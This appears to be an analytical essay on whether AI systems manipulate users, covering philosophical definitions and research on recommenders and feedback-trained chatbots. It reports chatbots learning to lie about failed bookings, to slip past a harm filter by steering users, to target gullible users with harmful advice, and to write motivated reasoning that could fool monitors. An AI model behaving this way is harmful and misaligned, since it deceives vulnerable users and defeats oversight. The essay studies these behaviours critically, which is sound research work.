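When Klenk wrote this, he regarded chatbots tuned to influence their users as a possible future development. Meta and OpenAI have since trained chatbots on their users' reactions, so his account now applies to real products. He also admits that it risks classifying all generative AI as manipulative, because a model that merely predicts text isn't aimed at revealing reasons either. He thinks this would be unhelpful, since some uses of generative AI are surely legitimate.

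*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) examines what it takes to be manipulated, rather than what it takes to manipulate. Klenk argues that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife, Desdemona, has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Klenk points out that Othello's belief would be just as manipulated if Iago turned out to be a machine. If Othello had got the same belief from a bad dream, the result would still have been tragic, but he would not have been manipulated.

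This avoids the problem of the chatbot's mind, but it makes the word "manipulated" less useful for deciding whether anyone wronged the lonely user. To show that she was manipulated into staying at home, we would first have to show that an injustice explains why she stayed. A company might commit an injustice by carelessly exposing her to this kind of influence, but that claim would need a separate argument.

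### Tarsney: what the user would endorse

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) wants to hold AI to stricter standards than people apply to each other, and to do so without attributing beliefs or intentions to software. He argues that a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian politician is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head".

For Tarsney, a statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move a person's behaviour further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". Under these conditions, she has been presented with all the publicly available information relevant to the choice and has had enough time to think about it. She doesn't have to reason well or draw the right conclusions. Tarsney keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could approximate them and see what people endorse.

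Tarsney rejects a standard based on what is actually good for people. An AI system that met such a standard might exaggerate the health benefits of exercise to make people fitter, and its developers would have to decide what counts as good for everyone. He would rather leave that judgement to the people the system influences.

Suppose the chatbot's replies tend to make people like the lonely user stay in, and she would have accepted an invitation if she had not spoken to it first. Researchers could show her the evidence on heavy chatbot use, explain how the company trained the model, give her a week to think, and ask which choice she endorses. If she says she should have gone out, the replies were manipulative on Tarsney's definition, whether they came from Anna's chatbot or David's.

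The definition has trouble with two features of her case. Her friend's reason for cancelling dinner may be the most relevant fact, but it isn't publicly available, so she could meet Tarsney's conditions without learning it. More seriously, she now sincerely prefers the chatbot's company. Even with all the evidence, she might endorse staying in, although she would have endorsed going out a few months earlier. The definition doesn't specify which values to use. If researchers use her current ones, a system could pass the test by changing her values thoroughly enough. They could instead test each reply against the values she had just before it, but she might have accepted every step.

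Tarsney's proposal would also be laborious to apply directly, because researchers would have to compare people's original choices, their choices after using the system, and the choices they endorse under semi-ideal conditions. He estimates that evaluating a single model would take at least thousands of hours of human work. He therefore suggests training other AI systems to detect misleading output and add the missing context.

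Tarsney also criticizes Carroll and colleagues, who define manipulation partly in terms of a system acting as if it were intentionally pursuing an incentive. He replies that a system's behaviour might push people consistently in one direction without fitting any coherent set of aims. An example could be a chatbot that makes some users more isolated by flattering them and others by giving them bad advice.

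*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) also leaves intention out of its definition, but includes the method of influence as well as the result. It defines manipulative outputs as those likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviours, beliefs or preferences by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. This definition works better for the lonely user's changed preferences, because it depends on how the chatbot changed them and not on whether she approves of them now.

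### Comedians, nurses and honest advice

If the explanatory condition were the whole definition of manipulation, it would count comedians and nurses as manipulating people in their ordinary work. A comedian pauses before a punchline because audiences laugh more when she does. The pause doesn't give them anything to deliberate about, and it stays in the act because of its effect on them. A nurse speaks slowly and warmly while preparing an injection because she has found over the years that this helps patients relax.

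Pepp and colleagues also require the influence to bypass rational decision-making, but it isn't clear that this excludes the nurse. Her patient has to decide whether to accept the injection, and her manner makes it easier for him to agree without thinking much. Klenk argues that bypassing is a poor test. People often believe a credible source without reasoning it through, which is usually fine, while peer pressure and charm can manipulate people without obviously bypassing their reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists charming someone into wanting to please you as a manipulative tactic, so a warm manner can be manipulative.

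The explanatory condition therefore needs a more precise clause about the quality of the influence, which Barnhill's ideals could supply. If the injection is safe, the patient's calm is appropriate, so the nurse isn't making him fall short of any ideal. If she used the same manner to get him to accept a dangerous operation without asking about the risks, he would be calmer than he should be. The comedian's audience also responds appropriately, because it is laughing at something funny.

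Defenders of Pepp and colleagues could say that their account already allows for this. The Cardiff essay introduces bypassing as one way of making people fall short of an ideal, and it says that the Instagram viewers watched more propaganda than they would have rationally chosen to. The nurse's patient, by contrast, would presumably have chosen to accept a safe injection anyway. This reply seems right, but it requires somebody to judge how angry the lonely user should have been with her friend, and knowing how the company trained the chatbot isn't enough to make that judgment.

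Klenk can accept that the nurse is manipulating her patient. In his earlier paper, he says the same about parents who use whatever gets a young child to do something, and about officials who design choices to steer people towards better decisions. They may care about the person's reasons, but they don't choose their methods to reveal those reasons. Klenk thinks such manipulation is often permissible, because he doesn't treat the word as a criticism. The comedian may not be a manipulator even on his account, since good timing can help an audience see why a joke is funny.

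Klenk's reply is consistent, but it makes the accusation against chatbots much weaker. Most people who say that a chatbot manipulated a lonely person mean that something went wrong. If a kind nurse also manipulates people, we can't tell from the accusation whether anything went wrong.

The accounts disagree most about honest advice. Suppose the chatbot truthfully tells the lonely user that her friend rarely cancels and that she usually enjoys their evenings together, which persuades her to accept the next invitation. The chatbot gives such advice only because training rewarded replies that users found persuasive.

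On Barnhill's account this is not manipulation, because the user ends up with accurate beliefs and a sensible desire to see her friend. Tarsney would agree, as long as the user would, under semi-ideal conditions, endorse going out. He doesn't even object to an AI system so trustworthy that people follow its advice without deliberating, if it leads them to choices they would endorse on informed reflection. The advice also passes the test set by Pepp and colleagues. Its tendency to persuade people explains why the chatbot gives it, but the advice persuades them by giving them reasons, so it doesn't bypass their decision-making.

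Klenk's definition implies that the advice is manipulative, because the chatbot would have said something else if that had worked better. But his proposed test wouldn't detect this, because a chatbot that aimed to reveal reasons would have given the same advice.

Klenk has identified a real problem with the chatbot, which is that it gives good advice only because users happened to prefer it. If they had preferred to hear that their friends didn't deserve them, the same training would have produced that reply instead. It still seems strange to call true and useful advice manipulation, so his account may be more useful for judging a whole system than for judging a single message.

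Barnhill herself now doubts that arguing about definitions is the most productive work for philosophers here. According to Jongepier and Klenk, she suggests asking what worries people when they call some online influence manipulative, and whether that kind of influence is a problem. One worry about the lonely user is that the chatbot flattered her when she needed better advice. Another is that she no longer wants what she used to want. Researchers can study how a system might cause this change without first agreeing on what to call it.

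## When optimization rewards changing the user

How much people click and watch depends partly on their tastes. A recommender trained for engagement can therefore raise its score by serving users' existing tastes or by changing them to ones that lead to more engagement. Computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely when training rewards changing people's tastes. They agree less about when a system that changes tastes intends to do so.

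### A path through the user

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) studies these rewards with causal influence diagrams, in which nodes stand for variables and arrows for direct causal influence. Squares are the system's decisions, diamonds are its score, and circles are the other relevant variables, such as the user's opinions. An arrow into a square represents information the system has when it decides.

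In one example, a recommender chooses which posts to show a user and tries to maximize clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on posts they like. They can also affect clicks indirectly, because a post may change the user's opinions and therefore what she clicks on. The designers want the system to use only the direct effect. Polarized people are easier to predict, and the designers don't want the system to polarize her for that reason.

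A system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions if its score depends on how its decision affects those opinions. The test compares two expected scores for an optimal policy, meaning a rule for choosing posts that earns the highest possible expected score. The first is what the policy earns, and the second is what it would earn if it showed the same posts but the user held the opinions that some other choice of posts would have produced. The incentive exists if the two scores differ for every optimal policy.

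Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this kind of incentive on a variable if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the score. The user's original opinions don't meet this condition because no post can change what she thought before she saw it, even though the system might gain from choosing those opinions. A path shows only that the incentive is possible, and whether it exists in a particular case depends on the numbers in the model.

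Designers can remove the incentive to change the user by changing how the system is scored. Everitt and colleagues suggest counting the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original tastes, so that the system gains nothing by changing her. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) point out in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that a user who became interested in politics by herself would then get few political posts, because the model would reflect her old tastes. Her tastes might also still change as a side effect of what she saw, because the new score doesn't reward the system for leaving them alone.

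### A three-day example

Suppose a video site shows a user either balanced or provocative content each day. What she watches depends on whether her tastes are broad or narrow.

| Her tastes that day | Balanced content | Provocative content |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Watches 5 minutes and stays broad | Watches 4 minutes and becomes narrow |
| Narrow | Watches 4 minutes and stays narrow | Watches 8 minutes and stays narrow |

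Suppose a user starts with broad tastes. She would spend 5 minutes a day on balanced content, or 4 minutes on provocative content the first day and 8 minutes on each of the next two. Balanced content scores higher over one day, by 5 minutes to 4, but provocative content scores higher over three days, by 20 minutes to 15.

The two cases have the same user and videos and differ only in the horizon. Over n days, balanced content earns 5n minutes and provocative content earns 8n − 4, so provocative content is ahead from the second day. Many systems have no fixed last day and give later minutes less weight than present ones. Here, provocative content has the higher weighted total in the long run if a minute tomorrow counts more than a quarter as much as a minute today.

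The test for an instrumental control incentive shows how much of the 20 minutes depends on the change in her tastes. If the site showed the same provocative videos but her tastes stayed broad, as they would have with balanced content, she would watch 4 minutes a day, or 12 in total. The other 8 minutes come from narrowing her tastes, so the incentive exists. It wouldn't exist over a single day, because her tastes would change too late to affect the system's score.

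A system may still fail to act on the incentive. It might try provocative content once, record 4 minutes instead of 5, and never try it two days running. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes incentives that are merely "present" from those that are "revealed", meaning the learner would tend to act on them given enough capacity and training, and those that are "pursued", meaning the learner does act on them.

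Kasirzadeh and Evans similarly distinguish between a recommender that could learn to tamper with its users and one that exploits the opportunity. A recommender exploits it if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on tastes. In the example, a system that plans three days ahead does this, because if tastes were fixed it would choose balanced content, which would yield 15 minutes rather than 12.

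### An A/B test that knows nothing about tastes

The system in the example doesn't need to plan. Suppose the company writes two simple rules, "always show balanced content" and "always show provocative content", and tries each on a thousand new users for three days. Software adds up the minutes for each rule and installs the one with the higher total. The balanced rule gets 15,000 minutes and the provocative rule gets 20,000, so the site starts showing only provocative content.

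Neither rule uses any information about the user, and the software stores only a total for each version. No part of the system represents anyone's tastes or predicts how they will change. But the change in tastes decides the result, because the balanced rule would have won if tastes had stayed broad or if the test had lasted only one day. The length of the test acts as a time horizon, even though neither rule calculates future effects. The provocative rule is on the site partly because it narrows people's tastes, so the narrowing meets the explanatory condition that some philosophers use in place of intention.

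Krueger and colleagues showed in a small game that selection can produce long-term strategies that the learners do not adopt on their own. In each round, a learner either cooperates or defects. A learner that defects gets half a point more now but a full point less in the next round. Like showing provocative content, cooperating brings a loss now and a larger gain later. The researchers trained the learners only on the current round, and the learners almost always defected, as intended.

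The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with slightly altered copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. This process exerts more control over behaviour than a single A/B test because it acts repeatedly and copies what the successful learners have learned. But both methods select behaviour by its results, and neither requires anyone to know how the behaviour produced them. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues raise the possibility that a company's ordinary retraining and tuning might push recommenders towards long-term manipulation in the same way.

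As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each learner to a different copy of the game after every round, so that another learner benefited from its actions. This greatly reduced cooperation in the game but did not work well in their simulated news recommender.

The three-day example suggests a possible reason. Suppose the site swaps the two groups of users between the two rules each day. Counting one user from each group, balanced content leads by 9 minutes to 8 after two days, but provocative content leads by 16 to 13 after three. This is because everyone is narrow by then, and the balanced rule is serving people whom the provocative rule has changed.

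### Simulated recommenders

In the news simulator that Krueger and colleagues built, showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic, and how often they used the service depended on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and by more. This extra change appeared only once accuracy passed about 60%. Below that, recommenders with population-based training changed users' interests less than the others did.

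Kasirzadeh and Evans then simulated a political recommender. It made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five users ranged from strongly left to strongly right. The strongly left user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Posts from the opposing side made users more partisan, an effect the researchers based loosely on studies of social media.

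The recommender learned to polarize every user except the centrist. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their preferences. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on but which pushed them further left. For the second half, it showed them mostly left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on users it had not been trained on.

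A much cruder recommender, which chose at random for ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. The polarizing strategy therefore gained the system little, yet repeated training runs still converged on it. Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately chose a learning method that provably approaches the best policy. That method was well suited to testing whether the incentive existed, but it is a poor guide to how often a commercial system trained by less exact methods would learn the polarizing strategy.

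*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared recommenders with different time horizons, using simulated users who gradually adopted preferences that suited the content they expected to see. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drew these users strongly towards one kind of preference, and a short-sighted one did so less strongly.

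The long-term system got more engagement than the short-sighted one, 7.49 against 5.71 on the researchers' scale. But judged by users' original preferences, its recommendations scored −0.08, against 1.99 for the short-sighted system. The researchers then trained another long-term system whose training objective also took account of users' original preferences and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. Its recommendations scored 6.21 by the original preferences, and its engagement was 5.28. That is almost 30% less engagement than the first long-term system got, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but that a company might not accept.

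### Shortening the horizon

These results make short-sightedness look like a partial remedy at best. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains that the horizon affects influence in several ways. If a kind of influence takes ten steps, a system whose training covers only five can't carry it out. A short horizon may also leave too little time for influence to become worthwhile, as in the one-day version of the example.

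But a short horizon can also hide the downsides of influence. Suppose the provocative videos were clickbait, and the user watched for 6 minutes on the first day but was so disappointed that she watched only 3 minutes a day afterwards. Clickbait would produce more watch time over one day (6 minutes rather than 5) but less over three (12 rather than 15). Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

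Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for simple cases where a user has two possible states and can't go back once she has changed. If the long-run average score after the change can be higher than the best average without it, every optimal policy changes her over a long enough horizon. The three-day example is such a case, with an average of 8 minutes a day after the change and 5 without it.

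A designer could instead change which of the user's preferences the score uses. Minutes watched measure what she wants on the day, so once her tastes are narrow, the system gets full credit for satisfying them. Judging everything by her original tastes would avoid this, but if they were already narrow when the system learned them, the score would reward keeping them narrow even if she later wanted something else.

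The 2024 paper compares eight such objectives and finds problems with all of them. One of the most cautious allows a policy only if every version of the user would rate it at least as highly as having no system. In the paper's main example, a recommender can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would hate this beforehand but be glad of it afterwards, so this objective does not allow the recommender to do anything.

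We can't determine from the mathematics alone whether Bob's original preferences should count for more. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI personal trainer that could nudge a tired woman, Diana, to exercise. She dislikes the nudges now but would approve of them once she had more energy. They gave this case the same states, actions and scores as Bob's. Many people would favor Bob's original preferences but Diana's later ones, and a formula based only on the scores has to treat the two cases alike.

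### From simulated users to real ones

In all of these simulations, the researchers decided in advance how content would change people. The experiments can show that a learning system finds and uses such an effect when it exists, but not whether real people respond this way or how strongly. If opposing posts had made Kasirzadeh and Evans's users more moderate, the recommender could not have used those posts to polarize them. Carroll and colleagues say in their 2022 paper that they chose a setup in which a long-term system would act on its incentive, and that not all real settings will be like this.

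Small differences in people's reactions can change which content gets more viewing time. If a narrow user watched 5 minutes of provocative content instead of 8, provocative content would get 14 minutes over three days, less than balanced content. The causal influence diagram would be the same. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives and requires the causal relationships to be known already.

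Preferences are also hard to observe. In the example, the table shows that the user's tastes narrowed. A real company would see only that she watched for 4 minutes, then 8, then 8. Her tastes might have narrowed, but she might also have got used to the site or had more free time. The 2022 method infers preferences from people's choices, which requires an assumption about how the two are related.

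Even if researchers could measure how a user changed, they would also need to know how she would have changed without the system. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as a stand-in for having no recommender. In their simulation, random recommendations moved users in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders, so the choice of baseline affected how large the influence seemed. Without the system, a real user might have read a book, gone out, or opened a different app with its own recommender.

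### When the system intends the change

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes possible notions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The three-day example shows an incentive but does not settle the other three. Whether the influence is covert depends on what the user understands about the site, and whether it harms her depends on what she would have been like without it. Carroll and colleagues see a reason to consider intent as well, because a system that is only trying out actions at random may do something harmful that its score rewards.

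Several researchers have tried to define intent precisely enough to apply it to software. A hypothetical planner helps compare their definitions. It contains the whole table from the example, including the user's tastes, and chooses the three-day plan with the highest predicted total. It shows the user the same videos as the rule that won the A/B test.

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner's definition, as Carroll and colleagues summarize it, relies on the system's model of the world and its utility function, which measures how good each outcome is for it. Roughly, a system intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to be better. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) explains how the definition extends to outcomes. To intend an outcome, the system must intend to influence the relevant variable,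 and the outcome must be possible under its policy and the best one for it.

The planner meets these conditions. It predicts that the provocative plan will score highest, it chooses that plan because of its effect on the user's tastes, and narrow tastes maximize its score. The A/B-tested rule has no model of the world and no utility function, so it has no intentions of this kind.

Ward and colleagues object that the definition gives the wrong answer when the best outcome depends on luck. Suppose a user sometimes falls asleep with an app running, which gives the recommender its highest score. The definition implies that the recommender intends her to "watch" while asleep, which it can't influence, but doesn't intend her to watch while awake, which it can influence.

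Hal Ashton's definitions of intent draw on criminal law. Under the most basic one, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The planner meets this definition if it can detect narrow tastes, perhaps from how long the user watches. The A/B-tested rule does not, because it has no foresight and the software around it records minutes watched, not tastes. An analyst at the company might work out from the results what had happened, but that would give the analyst foresight, not the rule.

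It is unclear whether the behavior of Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender counts as foresight. It tracked each user's clicks and reliably polarized people before the polarization increased its reward, but it had learned which recommendations led to reward without building an explicit model of anyone's opinions. Carroll and colleagues note that any world model such systems have is often implicit and hard to examine.

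Ward and colleagues base their own definition of intent on the reasons for a choice. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have found some other action just as good, had that action also been guaranteed to produce the outcome. This precisely distinguishes two of the engineers who might have built the lonely user's chatbot. If users were certain to drift away from their friends anyway, Anna would no longer need a chatbot that isolated them, but Ben would make the same choice because he only wanted high ratings.

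By this definition, the planner intends to narrow the user's tastes. A plan that shows balanced content on the first day and provocative content on the other two normally earns 5 + 4 + 8 = 17 minutes, less than the 20 the planner's own plan earns. But if the user's tastes were certain to narrow by the second day whatever she was shown, it would earn 5 + 8 + 8 = 21. The planner would then have no reason to show her provocative content on the first day, so it must have done so to change her tastes.

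Ward and colleagues also offer a version that depends only on behaviour, for cases where nobody can see the system's model. The test is whether the system would act differently if the outcome were guaranteed. The installed A/B rule would not act differently, because it shows provocative content whatever happens.

The answer is less clear if we treat the whole process of testing and installing as the system. Suppose the company repeated the test with users whose tastes were certain to be narrow from the second day. With only the original two rules, the process would pick the provocative one again, by 20 minutes to 13, and so would not count as having intended the narrowing. If both tests had also included the plan that starts with balanced content, that plan would have lost the original test and won the repeat. Because its choice would have changed, the process would count as having intended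 to narrow people's tastes.

Whether the process had an intention seems like something that shouldn't depend on which versions the company listed. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it is more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent. The definition fits an A/B test poorly. The test has an incentive to narrow tastes and acts on it, but there is little reason to say that it intends to narrow them.

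Chatbots may fit better, because they can adjust to what they are told. When Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user mentioned a banana straight away, it stopped hinting, which is evidence that it had intended to make the user say the word. Researchers could run a similar test on the lonely user's chatbot by telling it that she has already decided to stay in. If it kept criticizing her friend exactly as before, it was probably not doing so to keep her at home.

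If the chatbot stopped, the result would be harder to interpret. GPT-4 agreed to translate French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, it refused because the extra sentence named the explosive and made the text's subject clear. Telling the chatbot that the lonely user is staying in could also change its reply for reasons unrelated to wanting her to stay.

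## Experiments that train chatbots on user approval

The recommenders in those simulations could only choose what to show people. A chatbot can also flatter, lie and give advice, so training it on approval could teach it a much wider range of behavior. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. The model already had safety training and at first behaved well in most of the test conversations. Nobody told it to harm anyone, but within a few rounds of training on the feedback, it began to encourage users who were tempted by theft, violence or drugs.

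### The training loop

The researchers had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write about 128,000 opening situations, such as a message from someone struggling to quit smoking. Each round of training then had four steps:

1. The chatbot talks to simulated users in a sample of these situations.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The software counts the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
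4. An update makes the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely.

The updated chatbot then repeated the same steps until the ratings stopped rising. This process doesn't require the chatbot to plan. Williams and colleagues were surprised that it could learn harmful behaviour just from random variation in its replies, because the highest-rated replies often conflicted with its safety training.

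The researchers wrote the users' tastes into the rating model's instructions. Some users were gameable, meaning a chatbot could get positive feedback from them by harmful means. For conversations about overspending, for example, the researchers wrote that a gameable user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". Like the experiments with simulated recommenders, this one therefore can't show how many real people have such tastes.

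### What the chatbot learned

In the therapy setting, users described a temptation or a bad habit, such as gambling, drinking or withdrawing from other people. One user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for them. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. In the political setting, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

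In the booking setting, the chatbot used a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the chatbot learned three ways to avoid mentioning them: saying that the booking had gone through, asking for more details as though nothing had happened, or suggesting that the trip might be a bad idea. Its standing instructions included a reminder that users wouldn't know about an error unless it told them, so lying about the booking was not hard to learn.

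In the advice setting, users were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Another model estimated how likely the conversation was to make them go ahead. Users who went ahead reported a good experience and tended to rate the chatbot's next reply more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.

These settings reward different things. The therapy and political conversations ended after one reply, so nothing the user did later could affect the score. The chatbot won approval by telling people what they already wanted to hear, and any harm was a side effect, as it is for Ben, the engineer who only wants high ratings. In the booking setting, the lie scored well because it gave the user a false belief. The advice setting was the only one where the chatbot scored better by changing what the user did, much as the system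 in the recommender example scores better by changing the user's opinions. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting was unrealistic, because harmful choices don't usually make people happier with their adviser.

Problematic behaviour also rose significantly when the researchers trained three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Llama model. A different training method gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

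### Targeting the few who approve

Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, because most people who tell a therapist about a drug problem don't want encouragement to take more drugs. The gameable users still rewarded encouragement, while the others rewarded advice against the harmful behaviour. The chatbot could see notes on each user's character, which described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

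Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and treat the rest properly, which earned more approval than treating everyone alike. A company that checked 100 random conversations would find about two with gameable users, and might easily mistake the harmful replies for isolated errors.

Targeting looks easy when the chatbot has notes describing a user as gullible, so the researchers tried other cues on a population in which half the users were gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target those described as gullible. In another version, there were no notes and both kinds of user began with the same message, so the chatbot had to use the rest of the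 conversation to tell them apart. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

The version with favourite colours shows that a chatbot, unlike a swindler, can pick out gullible people without any idea of who is gullible, because it can use any cue that correlates with approval. This matters for definitions like Susser and colleagues', on which a manipulator targets and exploits a weakness. The trained chatbot treated weak people worse than others, but it would have treated people who liked red worse if they had been the ones who approved. It might respond to what time the lonely user writes, or how often she mentions her friends, without representing her as lonely.

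### Filters and standard tests

To keep the chatbot from learning harmful behavior, Williams and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each update. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

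In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filtering model had access to the failed booking, and its instructions classified hiding an error as deceptive, but it often missed this subtler steering.

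Selection is enough to explain the chatbot's switch from lying to hinting, though we would suspect cunning in a person who made the same switch after being caught. The filter removed the lies it detected, but users still disliked errors, so training strengthened any other behavior that avoided mentioning an error and got past the filter.

The researchers also tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. But they improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests, which could make a developer more confident in a model that was still harmful.

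Those tests were poor at detecting the problem in any case. The sycophancy tests measured whether a model changed its answer to a quiz question when the user suggested an answer, and whether it praised a poem more when the user said they liked it. The toxicity test had the model complete unfinished sentences. Models trained on gameable feedback often scored about the same as before, and when only 2% of users in the therapy setting were gameable, the difference disappeared. A quiz question doesn't suggest that the user would welcome encouragement to gamble, so it doesn't trigger the learned behavior.

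### What the chatbot wrote before it answered

Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on therapy conversations in which 10% of users were gameable, then asked it to write out its reasoning in a private scratchpad before replying. One simulated user, Pedro, had gone three days without methamphetamine and was afraid he would lose his job because he was so exhausted. He asked whether he should take a little to get through the week.

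The researchers gave the chatbot two versions of Pedro's notes. When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the chatbot planned to warn him about relapsing and suggested exercise or meditation. When they described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, it told him he needed a small hit to keep his job. In its scratchpad, the chatbot justified this mainly as being for Pedro's own good, saying that he needed his income and deserved to feel worthy. But it also planned to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy".

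In the reasoning that the researchers read, the chatbot almost always defended harmful advice as good for the user, though it often expressed a willingness to deceive the user for that supposed benefit. In rare cases it gave openly harmful aims, such as keeping control over the user's life. The researchers also invented a user whom thousands of doctors expected to die if he took methamphetamine. In 20 attempts, the chatbot nearly always recommended the drug and advised against it only once. In one scratchpad, it reversed the facts and wrote that he would die without the drug.

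Williams and colleagues say that these passages would be evidence of an intent to manipulate if they reflected how the model reached its replies. The passage about keeping Pedro in therapy describes a method, an aim and a connection between them, which fits the weaker sense of intention that allows for planning by software. However, there are several reasons to interpret these passages cautiously.

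The extreme scratchpad instructions told the chatbot to state its goals, justify them, and keep asking why until it reached the "root" of its motivation. With milder instructions, it tended to say vaguely that it was acting for the user's benefit. A model required to state a deep motive will probably write one down whether or not such a motive affected its reply.

The chatbot had also learned its behaviour without a scratchpad, so written reasoning of this kind was not what made it encourage gameable users. Other researchers have found that models' written reasoning can leave out what determined their answers. The scratchpad could still be a fair description of some process inside the model, but the text alone can't establish that.

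Even taken at face value, the reasoning mostly describes a chatbot that is trying to help but is misguided. If the chatbot sincerely thought that Pedro needed the drug, its encouragement would not be manipulation under Noggle's 1996 test, because it would not be trying to lead him astray. It probably would still be manipulation under Barnhill's account, which depends only on the influence. So a reader who treats the scratchpads as proof of intent has to explain why the few sinister ones are better evidence than the many kindly ones.

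### Reasoning towards a trained conclusion

Williams and colleagues call this pattern motivated reasoning produced by training. In people, motivated reasoning means looking for arguments that support a conclusion they already want to reach. For example, a smoker might dwell on a grandfather who smoked until he was 95.

Howe and Carroll (2025) studied the pattern directly in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They again used a small Llama model, but this time it wrote out its reasoning during training as well. In one task, they rewarded it for recommending an immediate benefit over a larger, later one. They then gave it written principles that favoured the larger benefit and asked it to work through them before answering. As training went on, the model followed the principles less often and increasingly twisted them to fit the answer it had learned to give.

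A model trained to recommend safe options justified them even under principles that favoured risk, and one trained to recommend risky options did the same under principles that favoured safety. The training therefore explains the conclusions better than the arguments do. In the main version of the experiment, the researchers prompted the model to give its own view before working through the principles, which encourages this kind of justification. When they simply told it to follow the principles, it did so more often, but motivated reasoning usually still increased with training.

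Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. Written reasoning is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, and motivated if the process itself is biased towards a fixed conclusion, even if the text records it accurately. Pedro's chatbot might really have reasoned its way to recommending the drug, with each step biased towards an answer that training had already made likely. Motivated reasoning poses a similar practical danger, because it can lead a small monitoring model to approve an answer it would otherwise have rejected.

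The comparison with human motives is limited. The smoker makes bad arguments because he wants to keep smoking, but the model's past rewards are enough to explain its bad arguments without assuming a similar motive.

Behaviour may be better evidence of intent than the scratchpads. Under Ward and colleagues' definition of intent, the question would be whether the chatbot would still encourage Pedro if his approval were guaranteed. The two versions of his notes come close to such a test, because they differ only in his character. They show that the chatbot's advice depends on a trait associated with approval in training, but not that it depends on the chatbot expecting approval.

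### One reply, or two

The chatbot replied once in the therapy and political conversations and twice in the booking and advice conversations. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, but this was unstable and did not significantly increase harm compared with the short version. They blame their training method and predict that better methods will make long-term manipulation more effective.

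The experiment is limited as evidence about grooming because the overspender wanted approval for overspending before the conversation began, and nobody measured whether he wanted it more afterwards. Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" over "feedback tampering" because tampering suggests deeper and more lasting changes, such as to a person's values. Their chatbot could plausibly have taken the lonely user's side on the evening of the cancelled dinner, but the experiment has no example of a change like hers over the following weeks, when she came to prefer the chatbot's company.

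### Tests with human evaluators

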